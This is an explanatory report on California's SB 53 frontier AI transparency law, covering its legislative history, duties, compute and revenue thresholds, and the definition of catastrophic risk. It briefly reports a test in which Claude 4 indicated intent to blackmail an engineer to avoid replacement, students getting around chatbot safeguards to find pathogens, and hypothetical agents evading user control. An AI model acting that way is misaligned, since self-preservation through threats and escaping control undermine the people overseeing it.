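# Catastrophic risk assessment and disclosure under California's SB 53

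## What the Act requires and where it came from

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a California law on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It requires the largest companies that train these models to disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and puts lighter duties on the rest. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*, no other state had yet enacted a statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI.

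The Act lets developers choose their own tests and decide what level of danger should stop a release. It sets no safety standard itself. Only the largest companies must publish how they make these choices and then follow what they have published. The state also receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, neither of which the public sees.

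### Basic concepts

The enacted text, reproduced in the online law collection AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fit this definition, but the system that recommends shows to Netflix users does not, because it learns from viewing habits and performs a single task.

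Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Lawmakers use it as a rough measure of ability because, as the September version of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains, progress in AI has come mostly from putting more resources into training. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to perform that many. The count includes any later fine-tuning (further training, often for a particular task) and reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty).

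A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help someone else do it. Testers set tasks that stand in for the harmful act, such as planning the steps of a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer network, and score how far the model gets. The developer can then compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own rules require more assessment or stronger safeguards. The committee described an informal exercise of this type at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where students explored whether chatbots could help people without special training create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the students had got around the chatbots' safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. Such a result is hard to interpret without a comparison, because some of the same information may be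 available through a web search.

Other tests look at what a model tends to do when it has the chance. The committee described one in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that a newer model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model's response indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic disclosed the result in the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Companies were already writing these cards before the Act, but the level of detail varied widely, and committee staff warned that this could make some models look inherently safer than others.

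### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The Act was the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, to regulate frontier models. The legislature sent the first, SB 1047, to the governor in 2024. That bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and write auditing standards. It would have regulated conduct as well as disclosure by requiring safeguards and outside audits and banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

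Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case, agreeing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only law might well be warranted while Congress did nothing. But Newsom objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science."

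To supply that basis, the governor convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill. Its principle was "trust but verify," under which companies disclose what they know about their models' risks and others check it. The report also recommended incident reporting, third-party assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

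SB 53 already existed by then as a smaller bill. Wiener had introduced it on January 7, 2025, with whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. According to the legislative tracker Plural Policy (2025), the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28. On July 9, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced the disclosure duties that now make up most of the Act and credited the working group's report for them. The timing was favorable because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to strip from a federal budget bill a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI.

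The July version of the bill required more than the final law. The same Assembly committee's July 16 analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described a text that required developers to set out their safety protocols "in specific detail" and to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. The text also allowed the Attorney General to rewrite the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The committee's own amendments added yearly third-party audits from 2030 and a $100 million revenue threshold to exempt startups.

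In early September, shortly before the final votes, amendments cut the bill back to address its opponents' concerns. They removed the audits and the Attorney General's rulemaking power, raised the revenue floor to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Assessments of internal use became confidential summaries for the state. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. The committee called the result "very light-touch" and observed that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. At least one change between July and September broadened the bill by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

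Anthropic backed the narrowed bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wanted further changes and argued, much as Newsom had in 2024, that small companies could also build dangerous models. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, and the Senate accepted the amended text 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

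In its signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office presented the Act as filling a gap left by Congress. The working group's three leaders wrote cautiously in the announcement that the Act "moves us towards" their principles. Senator Wiener has since been less satisfied. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that he thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

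The main duties have applied since January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment. California returned to outside assessment in 2026 with a separate law, SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

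### The duties and who bears them

The Act divides frontier developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations of its own. A large frontier developer also had gross revenues above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have every duty in the table, while other frontier developers have only those in the first group of rows. Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

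| Who is bound | What the developer must do | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and the developer's website and a means of contact | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
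| All frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, which may pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or state agencies; exempt from public-records requests |
| All frontier developers | Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours of discovering that risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
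| All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | At all times | No document results |
| All frontier developers | Describe and justify any redaction in a published document, and keep the full text for five years | On publication | The public sees the explanation, so far as secrecy permits |
| All frontier developers | Leave risk staff free to report dangers and violations, and give them notice of their rights | At all times; notice by permanent display or yearly in writing | The employees concerned |
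| Large frontier developers only | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how the company manages, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Large frontier developers only | Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| Large frontier developers only | Add to the transparency report summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the part played by third-party evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Before or at deployment | The public |
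| Large frontier developers only | Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing | Cal OES, in confidence; exempt from public-records requests |
| Large frontier developers only | Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | At all times | No document results |
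| Large frontier developers only | Run an anonymous internal channel for warnings from risk staff | Monthly updates to the person who reported; quarterly reports to officers and directors | The reporting employee, and officers and directors whom the report does not accuse |

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Developers can include the transparency report's information in a system card instead of writing a separate document.

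The split between the tiers matters most for the transparency report, where a smaller frontier developer can comply without mentioning catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum lists summaries of risk assessments among the duties of all frontier developers, but the Act requires them only from large developers.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of who and what the Act covers. Starting on the same date, Cal OES and the Attorney General must each produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated figures on the incidents and employee warnings they have reviewed. The CalCompute provisions do not take effect until the Legislature funds them.

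### The penalty clause

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to a developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document in compliant form, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty, so neither members of the public nor Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, can bring a case over a missing report.

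As worded, the civil penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenues of $500 million or less must still publish its transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act sets no civil penalty if it fails to do so. The Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

The $1 million cap is small for the companies it reaches, at most 0.2 percent of any large frontier developer's yearly revenue. The trade groups argued that it was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The enacted text has no such grace period. It also gives no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a framework that omits three required subjects breaks the law once or three times. A company's exposure could depend more on how violations are counted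 than on the cap.

### Whistleblower protections

The Act's whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, binds all frontier developers and protects "covered employees," meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this. Covered employees can sue, win attorney's fees and ask a court for an early order to stop retaliation. Once they show that their disclosure contributed to their treatment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same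 way regardless. Other staff depend on California's general whistleblower law, which, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, covers reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law. They can still report a large developer for departing from its own framework, because that now violates the Act. Neither law covers contractors, which is a serious gap because, as LawAI notes, frontier companies often hire them for red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow coverage to the late amendments.

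## Working out which developers and models are covered

The Act covers a company as a frontier developer if it has a foundation model, training that model took more than 10^26 operations, and the company itself used that much computing power. A frontier developer counts as a large one if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The compute count also determines which individual models are frontier models. Developers have to publish transparency reports only for frontier models, so a large frontier developer can release a smaller model without a report. Its frontier AI framework also has to apply only to its frontier models.

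### The four questions in order

Any general chatbot is a foundation model, but a model trained only on protein sequences probably is not, even if it took a lot of compute to train and could help someone design a toxin. For now, nearly all models that fail this test would also fall below the Act's compute threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI training, looked for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with at least a tenth of the threshold and found none.

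The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, counts integer and floating-point operations equally, so a chip's numerical precision does not affect the count. The total includes computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any other material modifications the developer makes. The Act does not mention the computing a model uses to answer its users, or specify whether to count failed experiments or the generation of artificial training data.

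If a training run is still under way, the computing power the company intends to use for it counts toward the frontier developer test. A company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer even if it never trains another.

The revenue test covers the whole corporate group and every line of business, not just AI. It is based on revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company's tier can change every January 1. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, and the Act gives it no grace period to write a framework.

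### Counting the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Some models send each token through only part of their network, so the formula counts only the parameters active for each token.

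Take a model with one trillion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

The original run used 9 × 10^25 operations, 10 percent below the threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Training on about 1.7 trillion more tokens in the original run would also have brought it to the threshold. The formula suits the original run better than reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at each problem, so a developer would normally calculate the compute for that stage from its records of chips and hours.

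If later training did not count, a developer could stop the original run just short of 10^26 operations and call everything afterwards fine-tuning. The count would also miss a growing part of what makes models capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, gives the computing used in the original run, or pretraining, as an example of a regulatory measure that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computing used while a model answers have both become more important. OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the change. Earlier GPT releases were each about a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 did not continue that pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that doing so would have required about 10^27 operations of pretraining.

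The Act's count therefore includes reinforcement learning, one of the two newer sources of ability, but excludes the other, the computing used to generate answers. Under this count, an update can also push a model over the compute threshold months after its release.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and lightly fine-tunes it for legal work. The original developer used 3 × 10^26 operations, and the company adds 10^22. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model because its total includes the original run, but the company is not a frontier developer because it did not use enough computing power itself. *California SB 53*, a compliance guide on the legal news site JD Supra, tells companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate its cumulative compute. That inventory is sensible, but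 a company that stopped there could wrongly conclude that the Act covers it.

The same wording leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that much computing itself. On a plain reading, nobody owes a transparency report for it. A corporate group might try to divide the work between two subsidiaries, since the Act combines affiliates' revenues but not their computing. That would be risky, because the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to further its purposes.

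A laboratory with no sales is a large frontier developer if it trains a frontier model and its parent has annual revenue of $10 billion, because the revenue of affiliates counts. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. That depends on whether they control the developer, and the Act does not define control. A minority investor with no power to direct the company would be hard to fit within the wording. An independent laboratory could therefore raise billions of dollars from such investors, train a frontier model and stay in the lighter tier while it had no sales.

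A developer can be covered before it finishes training a model. If it begins a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations, it immediately becomes a frontier developer because it intends to use that much computing power. It must then comply with the duties that apply at all times, such as the ban on misleading statements. The status of the half-trained model is less clear, since the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If thieves took the weights at 6 × 10^25 operations and someone was hurt as a result, the developer could argue that the stolen model was not a frontier model. If the developer instead abandoned the run at that point, it would no longer be a frontier developer, because it would not have used the required computing power and would no longer intend to.

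Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce a capable model far below the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Training a student model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Act counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model," but the student is a new model, so the computing that trained its teacher does not appear to count. If a teacher with one trillion active parameters wrote all 20 trillion tokens, that would take roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, and adding them would still leave the student at about half the threshold. A company that trained both models would be a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it could release the student without a transparency report.

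SB 53 has no geographic limit, so its definitions cover foreign developers as well as Californian ones. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is explicitly tied to territory. Its safety requirements bind companies that deploy a sufficiently large model in the EU, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). In California the practical limit is enforcement. The Attorney General would need a court with jurisdiction over the company, which usually means that the company does some business in the state. Enforcement would therefore be easier against a foreign laboratory that sells access to Californians than against one that only posts its weights online.

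### Which companies are over the lines

The Act creates no public register of frontier developers. Companies do not have to announce that they are covered or state in their transparency reports how much computing power they used to train a model. According to JD Supra, few companies had publicly disclosed crossing the Act's compute threshold, so any list has to combine outside estimates with companies' own disclosures.

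xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be over the 10^26 threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that only two models were above it, Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In a 2026 summary, it listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. That figure covers only runs with enough public information to make an estimate, so it is little guide to the size of the largest secret runs.

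OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta stand out when these estimates are considered alongside other evidence. Kodama and Chen name the first four among the developers that California and EU rules govern. Anthropic called itself a frontier developer when it published its compliance framework in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, found that all five had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five belong to corporate groups with revenues far above $500 million.

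| Company | Epoch AI's compute estimates | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now SpaceX's AI division | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26; Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Large frontier developer, on the strongest compute evidence |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, marked speculative | Large frontier developer, partly on its own description |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25; no figure for its reasoning models | Almost certainly a large frontier developer |
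| Google | No figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost certainly a large frontier developer |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 while still in training | Probably a large frontier developer |

There is little evidence about developers other than these five. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. All three exceed the revenue threshold, but Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes no model from any of them trained with more than 10^26 operations. A published policy does not show that the Act covers a company, because companies began writing such policies voluntarily in 2023. The estimates also include no company in the lighter tier, so that tier may have been empty when the Act passed. The law firm Orrick wrote in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*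 (2025) that the Act was likely to reach only the largest developers for the time being.

The number of covered models should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection counts each new training run once and excludes later variants, some of which could need their own transparency reports.

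### How an outsider can check

Outsiders can use the formula above when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Epoch AI used it to estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If outsiders know what hardware was used and for how long, they can instead multiply the number of chips by their sustained speed and the length of the training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

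When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. To check the method, its researchers removed known models one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, enough to move a model estimated at 6 × 10^25 operations across the law's threshold. They do not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score higher for the same training compute. The leading companies now build their best models this way, so the method cannot be used for the models outsiders most need to estimate. Direct estimates also vary in accuracy, and according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, those labeled "confident" are accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30.

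Company-wide computing capacity is easier to estimate and shows which developers could cross the threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* put OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in under two days if they did nothing else. There is little doubt that a company of this size could train a frontier model, but it is uncertain which of its models are over the threshold.

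Revenue is simpler to check. Listed companies publish accounts, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* tracks revenue figures for private ones as well.

SB 53 relies on developers' own figures for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found the same reliance in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The executive order at least required developers above its threshold to report to the government. Under SB 53, a company that decides its model falls just below 10^26 operations does not have to tell anyone how it reached that figure.

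### Compute and revenue as measures of danger

Supporters of a compute threshold start from the link between training compute and ability, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also relied on. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores support this link, since they could not come within a factor of about two if the two were unrelated. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model. Developers are also unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, since Epoch AI estimates that training with a tenth of the Act's threshold costs tens of millions of dollars.

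The revenue threshold has a different purpose, which the Legislature describes in its findings as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford a compliance staff, but not of what a model can do, since a well-funded laboratory with no customers may train a model as capable as Google's.

Strong models can also fall below the compute threshold. The committee's analysis named OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. R1 is not among the 33 models that Epoch AI estimated at 10^25 or more. At least two of the committee's four examples therefore probably fall outside the definition that lawmakers adopted.

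As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of cyber ability that the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The report gives no training compute for GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the Act covers it. But if a closed model's abilities were dangerous enough to justify disclosure in the spring, an open-weight model with similar abilities in the autumn deserves at least as much attention, however much compute it took to train. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

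A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover too many models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for two years from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest training runs would exceed 10^28, more than 100 times the Act's threshold. Many ordinary models would then count as frontier models. The revenue threshold would still limit the heavier duties to large companies, and the Department of Technology's yearly review could lead the Legislature to change either threshold.

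New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the Future of Privacy Forum compared with SB 53 in 2025, applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, so it would have covered a well-funded developer with no revenue. By mid-2025, 33 known models had reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, while two had reached California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. SB 53 gives no California agency that power.

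The compute threshold identifies companies more reliably than models. Frontier laboratories have so much computing power that setting the threshold somewhat too high or too low would hardly change which of them the Act covers. For an individual model, the same error can decide whether the public sees a risk assessment, and the models most likely to escape coverage are those that a developer made capable without much training compute. A power to designate particular models would solve much of this problem, but developers would be less certain before training begins whether a model will be covered. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

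## Deciding which risks count as catastrophic

Once a developer knows that the Act covers its model, it has to work out which of the model's dangers to assess. The framework, the risk summaries and the ban on misleading statements all concern catastrophic risks, so a danger outside that definition largely escapes them. In the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, a danger is a catastrophic risk only if it meets all of these conditions:

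- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would exceed at least one of two limits: 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion worth of property damaged or lost.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would do at least one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

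The online summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* shortens the last condition to "CBRN uplift, autonomous crime, or loss of control." CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear, the four types of weapon, and uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone.

### Likelihood and contribution

The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material." In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, even if the harm has never happened before, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision.

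The Act sets a numerical threshold for harm but not for probability. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, and an even chance of killing 60 people amounts to 30. Both harms are large enough to count under the Act, but a developer could argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance is not material. A near-certain risk of killing 45 people cannot qualify, although it has more expected deaths than an even chance of killing 60. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' risk thresholds, argues for expected harm as the basic measure. Under the Act, a developer may use that measure or another.

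The developer's conduct must also contribute materially to the harm, though the model does not have to be the only cause. "Deployment" covers misuse by customers, "use" covers what the company does with its own models, and "storage" covers the risk of theft. The test in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, sounds stricter. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, it covered only harms that a developer "caused or materially enabled." A model can arguably contribute to an attack that would have happened without it, but it is harder to say that the model enabled that attack.

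It is unclear whether the threshold of 50 people applies to the whole harm or only to the part the model adds. Suppose a group could kill 30 people with a chemical weapon on its own and 70 with a model's help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would separate the baseline harm of 30 deaths from the 40 that AI adds. The Act's wording favors counting all 70, because the model contributed to the attack that killed them. A developer could reply that the Legislature was concerned with the danger AI adds, and that the 40 added deaths fall below the threshold.

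### Counting the harm

The Act's casualty threshold is more than 50 people. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's frontier AI framework, gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of severe harm, with no mention of injuries. Because this is only an example, it does not rule out counting the injured, but an assessment that counted only deaths would miss some risks that the Act covers.

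Property can be tangible or intangible, so it includes money in bank accounts and probably data, but it may not include every economic loss. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the threshold as $1 billion in "economic damages," but the statute requires damage to, or loss of, property. If a cyberattack closed a port for a week, destroying $100 million of equipment and costing businesses $3 billion in trade, the lost trade might not count. Stolen secrets might not count either, because the owner of a copied design still has the design.

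The harm must also come from a single incident, which the Act does not define. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," but the enacted text keeps only the incident. A court could infer that the Legislature meant to exclude campaigns made up of many smaller harms. But courts must interpret the Act liberally, which would support treating closely connected events as one incident. One release of a virus that kills people over several months would probably be a single incident, while ten releases in ten cities under one plan would be harder to classify.

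### What the model has to do

The weapons category covers a model that provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon on the Act's list, whether or not a person is in charge. The Act does not specify whether "expert-level" means help as good as an expert would give or help advanced enough to be useful to an expert. If a model helped someone build a conventional bomb that killed 200 people, the help would not count, because conventional explosives are not on the list.

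Cyberattacks and the listed crimes count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." The July text was broader. It covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack," with no condition about human involvement, and crimes committed with "limited human intervention," including any serious or violent felony. The enacted list is limited to murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense (obtaining property through lies).

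The crimes also raise a question about intent. Under the Act, the test is whether the model's conduct would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human," but the same conduct can be murder or an accident depending on what the human intended. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and the gas kills 60 people. A human operator who made that mistake might be guilty of manslaughter but not murder, and manslaughter is not on the list. An agent that opened the valve to kill people would fit the definition more easily, though a court would still have to decide what counts as intent in a machine.

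A model can meet the condition of evading control without committing a crime. An agent that deleted $1.1 billion worth of a company's data after its user told it to stop would probably qualify. An agent that deleted the data because it misunderstood an instruction, and stopped as soon as its user told it to, would not have evaded anyone's control, so the definition leaves out many disastrous malfunctions. Theft of a model's weights would not meet the condition by itself either, because the thieves, not the model, would have evaded the developer's control. The developer would still have to consider what the stolen model could do, such as help someone make a weapon.

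### The exclusions

The Act excludes risks from information that a model provides if it is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer. It could rely on a published laboratory manual, but the case is less clear if the relevant facts are scattered across 40 scientific papers and the model combines them into one working procedure. The Assembly committee cited this ability to combine information as a reason for the law. It said a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making a pathogen.

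That exclusion could also grow over time. If someone posts instructions from a chatbot on a public website, the website is not a foundation model, even though the instructions came from one. Read literally, the exclusion would then apply to every model that gives the same instructions. A court could avoid this result by looking at where the instructions originated.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A military cyber operation that used a frontier model could therefore fall outside it, but unlawful federal activity and operations by other governments would not.

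The Act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution, but it makes clear that a developer is not responsible for assessing a fault in, for example, a hospital's scheduling program merely because the program uses the developer's model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also asked lawmakers to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted text contains no such rule, so a developer that releases its weights should consider what others could foreseeably turn the model into.

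Finally, a loss in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as damage to property.

### Applying the definition

The table assumes that each scenario is foreseeable and material.

| Scenario | Catastrophic risk? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A model guides someone with basic laboratory training through making and releasing a virus that could kill thousands | Yes, if the help is expert-level and not already public in similar form | Help with a biological weapon counts even when a person is in charge |
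| An unsupervised agent steals $1.2 billion from a bank in one intrusion | Yes | One theft, over $1 billion, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Unsupervised agents commit 1,500 unrelated thefts of $1 million each | No | The total is $1.5 billion, but no single incident exceeds $1 million |
| A person directs a cyberattack that destroys $3 billion of equipment, using a model as an assistant | No | A human supervises the attack |
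| Accounts run by a model manipulate voters across a country | No | Manipulation is not a listed behavior, and the harm is not injury or property loss |
| An unsupervised agent's cyberattack causes a $2 billion fall in a company's share price and no other damage | No | Loss of equity value does not count |

Small changes to the facts can change these answers. In the virus case, the answer depends largely on whether the developer assesses the model before or after adding safeguards. A model that could guide the work but reliably refuses to do so may pose no material risk once it is released. The Act's framework provisions refer to "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and deal with safeguards separately, which suggests starting with the model's abilities. A developer that assessed the model only with its safeguards in place could overlook what would happen if they failed or someone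 stole the weights.

In the bank case, the agent's owner might have told it to make money and then left it alone. Giving an instruction at the start is probably not meaningful oversight of the theft, but approving the final transfer might be. If the bank recovered $400 million the next day, its final loss would be $800 million. The Act does not specify whether to subtract the recovery.

The 1,500 thefts might count as one incident if an agent exploited a single flaw in shared banking software to empty all the accounts overnight. The closer the thefts are in time, method and cause, the stronger the argument for adding them together. The July wording would have required a developer to consider even thefts spread over a year, if they formed one scheme.

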